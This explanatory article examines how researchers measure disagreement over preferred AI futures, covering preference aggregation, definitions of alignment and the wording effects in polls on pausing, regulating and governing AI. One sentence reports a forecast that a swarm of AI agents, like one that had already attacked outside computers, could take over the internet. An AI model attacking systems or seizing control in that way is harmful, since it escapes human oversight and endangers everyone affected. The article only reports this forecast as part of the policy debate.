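# Measuring disagreement over preferred outcomes of AI development

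## What does it mean to disagree about where AI should go?

People disagree about what kind of future they want with artificial intelligence (AI), how fast it should come and who should be in charge of it. Researchers have begun to measure that disagreement with surveys, interviews, group deliberation and mathematical models. They usually call the parties they study stakeholders, meaning any person, group or institution that affects AI development or is affected by it, from a national government to a translator who is losing work. A stakeholder's preferred outcome is the state of the world with AI that the stakeholder ranks above the alternatives on offer, so it depends on which alternatives are included.

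A public argument in September 2026 shows how much the word "disagreement" can cover. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei, and that President Donald Trump played down the danger. The argument is about speed, but also about where AI should end up, who should steer it, what is likely to happen, and how much each side would mind losing. Amodei and Trump disagree on only some of these.

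### End state, path and arrangement

An end state is the world someone hopes AI development will lead to. The most disputed question about end states is whether superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, should exist. A path is how to get there, whether by moving fast, moving slowly, or stopping until some condition is met. A governing arrangement determines who directs development, whether companies alone, national governments, or an international body.

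People can agree on one of these and disagree on another. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and until the idea had "strong public buy-in". The institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories accept the same path, but they do not all want to reach the same place. Among those quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes about what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary". They also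 describe the path differently. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, says that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", while the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that experts want to ban superintelligence. On the arrangement, the one-sentence statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

Amodei's essay covers all three. His end state is a world of abundance in which AI has cured most major diseases, and he thinks the cures could come within five to ten years. His path is slower than the present one, though he adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his arrangement, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked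 progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he announced, at the end of November 2026, that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was one company's choice of path and did not bind anyone else.

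Trump's objections are partly about arrangement too. In Ireland, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" but didn't specify any. He was much firmer about not working with China, telling reporters two weeks later, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (Al Jazeera, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*). Days before that second remark, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged world leaders to put guardrails on AI.

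### Rankings, and how much they matter to people

Suppose a researcher shows Ruth, Omar and Lena three governance scenarios for AI: a halt until developers can show that AI is safe, regulated development, and an open race between companies. Each person ranks the scenarios from best to worst. The table shows two possible sets of rankings.

| | Same first choice | Same last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | regulated, halt, race | halt, regulated, race |
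| Omar | regulated, race, halt | regulated, halt, race |
| Lena | regulated, halt, race | regulated, halt, race |

With the left-hand rankings, a pollster who asks only for favorites will find complete agreement. But if regulated development is no longer an option, say because the legislature has deadlocked, Omar wants the scenario that Ruth and Lena like least. With the right-hand rankings, the same pollster will report a split, although all three people would sign a petition against a race. By one simple count, the amount of agreement is the same in both columns, because in each the three people agree on two of the three pairs of scenarios. The pair they disagree on is different in each column.

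A ranking also leaves out how much people care. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) writes a preference as A > B, which records only that someone prefers A to B. Economists can also use a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The gaps between those numbers are meaningful only if they represent how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, and a ranking doesn't contain that information.

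Suppose the three people have the left-hand rankings, regulated development is off the table, and each scores the remaining two outcomes from 0 to 100. Ruth gives the halt 60 and the race 0. Lena gives them 10 and 5, so she only slightly prefers the halt. Omar gives the halt 5 and the race 90. The halt wins a vote two to one, but the race has the higher total score, 95 to 75. Korinek and Balwit call the adding-up rule utilitarian and compare it with a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which considers only the person who fares worst. The halt wins under that rule because its lowest score is Omar's 5, while the race's lowest is Ruth's 0. The winner therefore depends on the rule, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. Both score-based rules also make the strong assumption that a 90 from Omar means the same thing as a 90 from Ruth would.

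### What people want and what they expect

Omar may rank the halt last for different reasons, and his answer on the form would be the same for each. He may expect a rival country to ignore the halt and pull ahead. If so, he and Ruth want the same things but disagree about the facts, and good evidence that the halt would hold might persuade him to adopt her ranking. Or he may think that people who are ill now have a claim to the cures AI might bring, and that this claim outweighs the risk. Evidence about rival countries would then not change his ranking.

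The September argument mixes forecasts with preferences. Amodei's case for slowing down rests partly on a forecast. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, no better behaved than one that had already attacked outside computer systems, could take over the entire internet. Trump replied, as Superville and Tang reported it, that people were "bringing up things that won't happen", which is also a forecast. His line that "whoever wins with AI wins" is at least partly a forecast too, about what will happen to the country that comes second. He expresses a preference when he says, alongside that line, that America is ahead and he wants to keep it that way.

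Amodei is unusually open about how his view on slowing AI depends on the facts. He thinks the proposals to slow AI in 2023 made little sense at the time, because people could learn little about the dangers of strong models by studying the weak ones they had. He compares it to studying human psychology by running experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be worthwhile. He says he has worked on AI for twelve years in the belief that it could greatly improve human life, so he still wants the same outcome even though he now prefers a different path to it. Someone who read his 2023 and 2026 positions as statements of value would wrongly conclude that his values had changed. Surveys need questions written specifically to separate values from forecasts.

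### Allies on one question, opponents on another

Amodei argues that coordinated pacing could buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and Trump says he wants to keep that lead, so the two men agree on something. But we can't say whether they are aligned without a point of reference, just as we can't say whether Lyon is north without saying north of what.

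In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) define alignment by whom an agent is aligned with and on what. They calculate a misalignment score (roughly, the chance that two randomly drawn agents hold conflicting goals) for each problem area, then average across areas. They call pairs who agree closely in one area and clash in others "strange bedfellows". The superintelligence statement brought together many such pairs. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Their signatures show that Bannon and Rice both endorsed the text, but not what each would rank second.

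Bannon's signature also shows that members of the same group can disagree, since the president he once worked for has ruled out slowing down. Researchers therefore need to distinguish disagreement between groups from disagreement within them. Suppose that in one large country 55 percent of people prefer a halt to a race and 45 percent prefer the race, while in another large country the figures are reversed. A newspaper could truthfully report that one nation wants a halt and the other a race. But nationality would barely predict whether two people disagree, because two people picked at random from the same country would disagree 49.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.5 percent for two people from different countries.

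The same caution applies to claims about what "Washington" or "the industry" wants. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, Trump and his allies dismissed the idea, and Congress could not agree on anything. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report on how research might lower the risk of human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) would treat an institution as a single stakeholder only if its members are sufficiently aligned with one another, but they leave open how to tell when they are. Korinek and Balwit expect agreement to decrease as a group grows, so that a club can settle questions that a nation cannot. This is plausible, but they argue from general principles and offer no measurements.

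### "Aligned with whom?"

Much of this vocabulary comes from AI researchers. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue, and for years its definitions relied on the word "we". Korinek and Balwit review several of these definitions. Russell, for instance, warns against giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own", but it is unclear whether "our" refers to all of humanity or only part of it.

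Their remedy is to split the problem into direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, finds that it is making politics more polarized, and leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants, but his goals conflict with society's, and better engineering will not remove that conflict.

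Other researchers reached the same conclusion in different ways. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) describes alignment as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. On that definition, a single AI very likely cannot be maximally aligned with two humans at once, since any two humans will have some conflicting desires or values. The paper also lists questions it leaves open, including which people count, how to combine their rankings and what exactly "overlap" means. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) describes alignment as a relationship among the AI system, its user, its developer and society, and adds that "society is not a monolith". Critch and Krueger stress that conflict tends to arise even where there was none at first. If a small team builds a powerful system, outsiders will want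 a share in controlling it, and the builders may come to disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed what they would do.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found an obstacle to combining everyone's preferences and aligning the system with the result. Suppose Ruth ranks the halt first, then regulation, then the race. Omar prefers regulation, then the race, then the halt. Lena puts the race first, the halt second and regulation last, because she thinks rules would constrain only the companies that obey them. In votes between two scenarios at a time, the halt beats regulation, regulation beats the race, and the race beats the halt, each by two to one, so the group has no first choice even though each member does. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. If a rule for three or more options always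 turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options only by how people rank those two, then it must let one person's preferences decide every outcome.

Korinek and Balwit respond by requiring only a partial ranking. Members of a society may all prefer A to both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C, and a system can still respect the preferences they share. The left-hand column of the table shows this pattern, with regulated development as A. Gabriel and colleagues are wary of adding up and weighing people's interests at all. They argue that some conflicts are better handled by rights, which protect a person even when the sum of other people's interests favors overriding them, and that the principles for an AI system should come out of a fair public process. People who hold this view can still use a measurement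 of disagreement to locate conflicts, but they would object to using the numbers to pick the winning policy.

### Agreeing on what to avoid

Critch and Krueger note that there is much room for debate about what an "aligned" system could be when its stakeholders hold diverse values. But hardly anyone disputes that a world in which humans could not survive would be a bad outcome. They suggest that there may be many more outcomes that nearly everyone would rank below the status quo, and so the idea of misalignment "might be more agreeably meaningful than alignment". For their own purposes, they call a system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

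This is the pattern in the right-hand column of the table, where the three people disagree about the best scenario but agree on the worst. Critch and Krueger offer it as an observation and do not test it. The observation is hard to doubt for extinction but less certain for outcomes short of it. They restrict their report to human survival partly to avoid arguments over what else would count as a global catastrophe. They also note that if no biological humans remained but digital copies of human minds carried on, people could disagree about whether humanity had died out.

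The observation also fits end states better than paths. Omar, in the left-hand column, likes a halt least of all, and Trump talks about a slowdown as something to prevent, a scheme to "stop our progress". He may fully agree with Amodei about how bad a catastrophe would be, but he says it is not coming. Researchers who ask people which outcomes they would refuse to accept may well find more common ground than those who ask for favorites, provided the list describes outcomes. If it includes a halt or a race, some people can reject as the worst case what others see as a safeguard, because their answers depend partly on what they expect each policy to lead to.

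## How do surveys ask people to choose an AI future?

Researchers usually write a fixed list of possible futures and ask each respondent to pick one, pick several or rate each. This method is cheap, works as well with fifty thousand people as with two thousand, and produces percentages that are easy to quote. But respondents can't choose a future that isn't on the list, and support for the same policy can shift by 40 points when the alternative to it changes.

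### Twelve futures from a book

In August 2017 Max Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a book about what might happen as AI overtakes humans, and the Future of Life Institute put an accompanying questionnaire on its website. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 participants. Tegmark asked them whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should control it if it arrived, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the book's twelve scenarios they preferred. The table condenses the scenario descriptions in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017). "Uploads" are human minds running on computers.

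| Scenario | Superintelligence | Life for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Several, living alongside people | Peace with cyborgs and uploads, thanks to property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | Runs society | Strict rules that most people welcome |
| Egalitarian utopia | None mentioned | Peace with cyborgs and uploads, no property, a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | One, which blocks any other | Helper robots, but technology never advances further |
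| Protector god | One, mostly hidden | Happiness, and a feeling of being in control |
| Enslaved god | One, which humans confine | Vast wealth, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | Takes control | Extinction |
| Descendants | Replaces humans | A graceful exit, with pride in the successors |
| Zookeeper | One, all-powerful | A few survivors, who lament their fate |
| 1984 | None | A surveillance state that bans some AI research |
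| Reversion | None | Pre-technological life in the style of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | None | Extinction by other means, such as nuclear war |

Tegmark charted people's preferences among the twelve futures and planned to keep updating the chart. It was a running tally of answers from whoever had visited the site.

Every scenario on this list combines several features. Someone who picks the egalitarian utopia may want the guaranteed income, the end of private property, or a world without superintelligence, and the tally counts them all as agreeing. Researchers can separate the effects of these features with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random.

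The scenarios also omit the conditional prohibition that the superintelligence statement later called for. Suppose Ruth wants no superintelligence for now and would otherwise like life to go on much as it does, under elected governments. To avoid superintelligence, she would have to choose a scenario with a police state, the loss of modern technology, or the abolition of property. Tegmark wrote the scenarios to provoke thought about the far future, and they do that well, but as survey options they would push Ruth into a category she doesn't belong in.

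The respondents also chose themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), the survey had drawn more than 50,000 people by the end of the year. People who seek out a questionnaire about superintelligence are unusually interested in the subject, and a margin of error doesn't account for that. It measures only the chance error in random sampling, which would have been less than one percentage point if the institute had picked 14,866 people at random.

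### Rating policies one at a time

The institute's next large survey, eight years later, was a more conventional poll. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and weighted their answers to match the national population. The firm asked about expert-level AI, which pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks.

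| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the firm calls ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Remainder | 4% | 4% |

The most quoted result is that 64 percent want superhuman AI either never (30 percent) or only once it is proven safe (34 percent). The two groups could protest together today but disagree if scientists later announced that it had been proven safe.

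The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 percent support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", counting only people who chose "as quickly as possible". Another 11 or 12 percent chose normal business processes, which arguably better describes how companies develop AI now. The firm Bryson Gillette counts both groups as "bought in" to development under current conditions. Its summary puts the combined group at "just under 1-in-10" for expert-level AI, but the table shows 17 percent, which fits the firm's breakdown by how much respondents knew about AI (18, 16 and 21 percent).

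The firm also asked people how strongly they supported or opposed several approaches to AI development. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73 percent support, and regulation like that for pharmaceuticals got about the same. An "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe got 64 percent.

Since 73 and 64 percent add up to 137, at least 37 percent of the sample must have supported both slow development and a pause. A person can find both acceptable, even though nobody can carry out both at once. The answers of people who work in AI or machine learning are harder to explain, because their most popular approach was heavy regulation, yet 52 percent of them supported unrestricted development. At least a few must have supported both. Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, and asking them to rate each approach separately doesn't prevent this.

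Respondents had also just read an explanation of what they were rating. The text on superhuman AI gave examples of what such AI could do and said that proponents see "enormous benefits" while critics "warn of extreme risks". It also said that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, which may well have made respondents keener on a pause. Without any explanation, though, people would have been rating whatever the phrase "superhuman AI" brought to mind, perhaps something from a film. The survey therefore measures the views of Americans who have just read this text, and these may differ from the views Americans usually hold.

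Researchers could measure the effect by showing the paragraph to a random half of the sample. They have tested single words this way. In a 2018 experiment with 2,000 people, described in *Appendix C* of a survey report on American attitudes to AI, respondents read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" should be carefully managed. Average agreement differed between versions by less than a tenth of a point on the answer scale. The choice of noun seems to matter little, at least when most people already accept the statement.

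### Picking a top three

People can support a dozen policies without caring much about most of them, so a survey can limit the number of choices to find out which matter most. Anthropic (2026) did this in the first round of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between November 1 and December 11, 2025. For one question, respondents chose the three measures they thought would do most to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest. The most common choice was holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47 percent). Respondents also chose prioritizing safety over growth (44 percent), independent watchdogs with real power (29 percent), and slowing AI development for safety (27 percent).

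In one survey, 64 percent of Americans supported an immediate pause, while in another, a month or two later, 27 percent chose slowing AI down. The content of the options can't easily explain the gap, because slowing is milder than pausing and should attract more people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, also found more support for the milder option: Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

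The difference in format alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 64 out of 100 people would support a pause. Of those 64, 27 also think slowing AI is one of the three most useful measures, while the other 37, including Ruth, rank liability, putting safety before growth, and watchdogs above it. A pollster who asks whether they support a pause will report 64 percent, and one who asks for their top three measures will report 27 percent for slowing AI. The two results are consistent, and the second does not show that 73 percent are against slowing down.

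Other features of the top-three question probably lowered the figure too. If everyone used all three picks, the shares add up to 300%, of which the four leading measures account for 147 points, so about half of the picks went to other options. Some options also overlap. Someone who wants AI slowed for safety's sake may feel that "safety over growth" already covers it and use the remaining picks elsewhere. The question was also about what would work, so Omar, who expects rival countries to ignore a slowdown, could leave it out even if he would welcome one they followed.

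Anthropic warns against comparing the percentages for hopes and fears in its survey. Respondents chose their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48 percent included curing diseases. They could choose any number of fears from a list of 20 possible harms, and 64 percent chose job loss. Because the limits differed, these figures don't show that fear of losing jobs is more widespread than hope for cures.

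Which figure to use depends on the decision. The 64 percent figure is more useful to a legislator who wants to know whether voters would tolerate a pause, and the 27 percent figure is more useful to a campaigner choosing which demand to put on a poster.

### The alternative on offer

Neither survey asked the same people both questions, so we can't tell how much of the 37-point gap comes from format, wording or sample. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes closer to a clean test. The institute asked 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, to compare approaches to the most advanced AI two at a time. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. They also preferred the standards, by 66 to 21, to a ban on systems more powerful than today's that would last until research proved such systems safe. They preferred the ban to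 no regulation by 63 to 17.

Support for the ban was therefore 21 percent or 63 percent, depending on the alternatives offered, so campaigners on either side could quote the poll accurately. The three results are consistent, since a public that ranks standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last would produce all of them. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63 percent as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for a ban, and that seems right.

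The institute found the same thing for local data centers, with identical wording for the ban. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose to have none built, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with guardrails.

The same 1,007 people also responded to statements that offered no alternative, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Only 21 percent preferred a similar-sounding ban when the alternative was standards. A voter could consistently give both answers, because the standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control, and someone who agreed with the statement could think those were enough. Some of the 64 percent who supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll would probably also have chosen strict standards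 over a pause if they had to pick one.

The options in this example also bundled regulation with other things. The description of the standards mentioned protection against bioweapons and loss of control, while the description of no regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The option of data centers with guardrails included worker retraining. People may have been voting for the listed protections as much as for regulation itself.

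A question can also mention a drawback for only one of the answers. The technology think tank ITIF (2024) asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if that allowed countries like China to take the lead. More chose the frontier (43 percent) than responsible development (35 percent). The question is fair if responsible development would let China take the lead, but that is a forecast, and respondents had to accept it to answer. The result might well have been different if the question had instead mentioned a drawback of staying at the frontier, such as a higher risk of a serious accident.

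A question's wording usually affects the size of a majority more than which side has it. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent when the choice was between mandatory standards and no regulation. Oversight led by at least five to two in all eight versions.

### Choosing who should be in charge

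Survey options are harder to write for institutions than for policies, because respondents may trust none of the institutions listed. RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a study presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a scale up to 10, 78 percent rated its importance 6 or higher, and 48 percent rated it 10.

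They then asked, "Who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "None of the above". The order of the options was randomized so that none would benefit from always being listed first.

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, which is surprising given that 72 percent of the sample had rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who worried about China leading were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, while those who cared most about monitoring leaned toward a multinational partnership.

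Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some of those respondents may have firmly believed that they could trust nobody on the list. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, one in five adults trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. Others may have wanted an option that wasn't listed. The institute's poll offered scientific organizations as possible decision makers, and international ones ranked first. Anthropic included independent experts, whom 43 percent trusted to make decisions about AI, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 15 percent for AI companies. The RAND list included no scientists and no nonprofit, although the question about monitoring had just named a nonprofit as an example of a responsible overseer.

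The phrase "manage and operate" causes another difficulty. Sargent and colleagues treat the answers as views on who should oversee advanced AI, but airlines operate planes while regulators oversee them. Lena might want a company to run the systems and the government to inspect them. She could then answer "private firms" and be counted with people who want companies to police themselves. In Anthropic's survey, 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, more than three times as many as trusted the federal government to make the decisions.

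Results also depend on whether people can say that they don't know. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with an interview podcast, that when Pew offers "Not sure" on questions about AI, the share who choose it sometimes reaches the high teens or low twenties. If a pollster removes that option, those people have to choose another answer. When the gap is as narrow as 43 to 35, their choices could decide which answer gets more support.

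### Who answers, and who pays for the question

YouGov and Cint, which supplied the panels for Anthropic and the AI Policy Institute, draw on people who have signed up to take online surveys. Because these people may not represent the population, pollsters weight their answers, counting underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, weighting on those traits won't correct the difference. In Anthropic's survey, 70 percent of people who don't use AI at all worried about job loss, compared with 54 percent of those who use it at work every day, so a panel with too few people who avoid technology would probably understate the worry. The survey's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points doesn't account for this kind of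 error.

The sponsors have interests as well. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its survey produced the 64 percent for a pause. Anthropic sells AI models and would have to slow down if governments required it, and its survey produced the 27 percent. Anthropic also used the announcement of the results to promote its own policy proposals. Each figure suits the organization that paid for it, but the question format was enough to produce it without any cheating. Anthropic also published the unflattering finding that its industry was the least trusted institution in the survey, and the AI Policy Institute released the full wording of its questions, which lets outsiders spot problems like the bundled options.

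Polls from organizations with less at stake also find that the public wants more caution, so this result isn't just a product of who sponsored the surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow.

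These polls are much less useful for measuring support for any particular policy. People who think AI is moving too fast could want a pause, strict standards or just a bit more patience from the companies. The October poll and the CBS News poll both came after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown. But neither repeated the 2025 questions about a pause or a top three, so they can't show whether those calls changed what the public wants.

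## What do people choose when they cannot have everything?

For its spring 2026 report *AI Governance*, the AI governance nonprofit Fathom asked Americans what they would give up to get the AI future they want. The firm Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online between January 29 and February 4, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, judged them again with a trade-off attached, and then chose between competing positions.

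### One survey, three formats

Child safety was rated highest. Fathom reports that 90 percent called it "very important", while Axios says 90 percent called it "important", which would be a weaker result. Near the bottom, 36 percent said it was very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure.

Mentioning a drawback in the question made little difference. Eighty-seven percent of respondents still thought it important to hold companies accountable for harm "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86 percent said the same of verifying that AI is trustworthy "even if it slows innovation". Disagreement appeared once respondents had to choose one thing over another.

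| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Keep work meaningful and secure, or let market forces decide | 66% | 23% |
| Support workers actively, or let the market adapt | 59% | 32% |
| Share decisions about AI, or leave them to companies | 53% | 35% |
| Build public AI infrastructure, or rely on private companies | 50% | 37% |
| Coordinate internationally on AGI, or keep full US control | 49% | 41% |

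Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Republicans were the only group that favored national control over coordination. Public infrastructure beat private companies by 13 points despite its poor rating, so people can have a clear preference on a question they don't consider urgent.

The stated downsides were probably easy to accept, since companies would bear the liability and "slows innovation" doesn't specify what would be delayed. Fathom concludes from these answers that Americans would give up some speed or innovation to get AI they can trust and companies they can hold to account. But in its summary of the same survey, Fathom also concludes that they want safeguards "not at the cost of speed, control, or American leadership". On child safety, the top-rated principle, Fathom found the public split between checking products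 before launch and launching them faster with continued monitoring. People who accept a delay in the abstract may well reject it when offered another way to get safety.

The questions about AGI show how much a question's format can change the result. With no trade-off mentioned, 83 percent supported slowing AGI development until the risks are better understood. Support for international cooperation was 47 percent, and it fell to 34 percent when respondents were told that the US would have to cede control. Only 41 percent chose full US control when it was one of two options, so the 34 percent figure doesn't mean that the other two-thirds of Americans insist on full control. Some of the people who wouldn't endorse ceding control evidently disliked full control more, or had no firm view.

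Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it does advocate for policy. *New Poll*, its press release for the report, presents the findings alongside state bills that would establish independent verification of AI products. Fathom deserves credit for also publishing the close splits, because they complicate the case for regulation.

### Why almost everyone agrees with a principle

Pollsters can get similarly near-unanimous support for fairly specific rules if they don't mention the downsides. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 89 percent supported making companies disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89 percent supported independent review before deployment, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block a risky system.

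Hardly anyone opposes safety, but people disagree about how much they would give up for it, and importance ratings don't measure this. Suppose Ruth would delay a new medical AI by up to two years to halve the chance of a serious accident, while Omar would accept a delay of up to two months. Both can truthfully rate safety "very important" and innovation "important", but they would vote differently on a bill that required a one-year delay for the same reduction in risk.

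A principle also lets each person fill in the details. Lena may support "verified as safe" because she pictures a company running its own tests, and Ruth because she pictures a government inspector with the power to refuse. If a pollster specifies which of the two does the verifying, one of the women will withdraw her support.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Either/or questions test one trade-off at a time, and respondents can read extra meaning into each option. "International coordination", for example, may suggest both caution and foreign influence. A conjoint experiment can separate these meanings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, July 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries in December 2025.

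Each proposal combined three features of AI regulation, and each feature had two versions. The objective was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible proposals.

For each question, a computer drew two different proposals at random and showed them side by side. The respondent picked one, then rated each on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each respondent saw nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described both benefits and risks, and the three sets appeared in random order.

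Because the computer drew the features at random, safety proposals came about equally often with government or company rules, and with national or international ones. If respondents picked safety proposals more often, safety itself must be the reason.

Researchers usually report the result as a marginal mean, which is how often respondents chose proposals with a given version of a feature, averaged over the proposals' other features. For version *l*, this is E[Y | X = *l*], where X is the version shown and Y is 1 if the respondent picked the proposal and 0 if not. When respondents choose between two proposals, a feature that nobody cares about has a marginal mean of 50 percent for both versions.

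### What people in seven countries chose

The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before seeing any proposals, they rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at an average of 5.28 out of 7.

Respondents chose 56 percent of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44 percent of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12.5 percentage points before rounding. They also preferred government rules to company rules and international rules to national ones, but by only 2.9 points each. The table shows the gaps by country. A minus sign means that respondents preferred the other option, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero at the 5 percent level.

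| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg's claim that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety is too strong for China and India, the two most populous. In both, the gap points toward safety but could be due to chance. Much of the uncertainty about India comes from weighting. Few Indians with little schooling answered, so the analysis counts some respondents as more than 17 people. Without weights, the gaps in both countries pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the Indian sample then over-represents graduates.

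Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than any other group that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7, but they barely cared whether the regulation promoted safety or innovation. Their strongest preference was for the government to write the rules. A poll that measured only support for regulation would rank China and Britain together at the top and would not show almost all of the differences between them.

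International rules were least popular in China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Americans had no clear preference, which fits the close split that Fathom found over coordination on AGI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the leading powers are protecting their countries' competitive position, as people do in trade policy. A treaty between the two governments would get little encouragement from either public.

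The preference for safety was similar across uses, at 12 points for the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare. International rules were most popular for warfare, where the gap was 5 points, compared with about 2 for the other uses. Respondents preferred government rules for policing and warfare but had no clear preference either way for the workplace.

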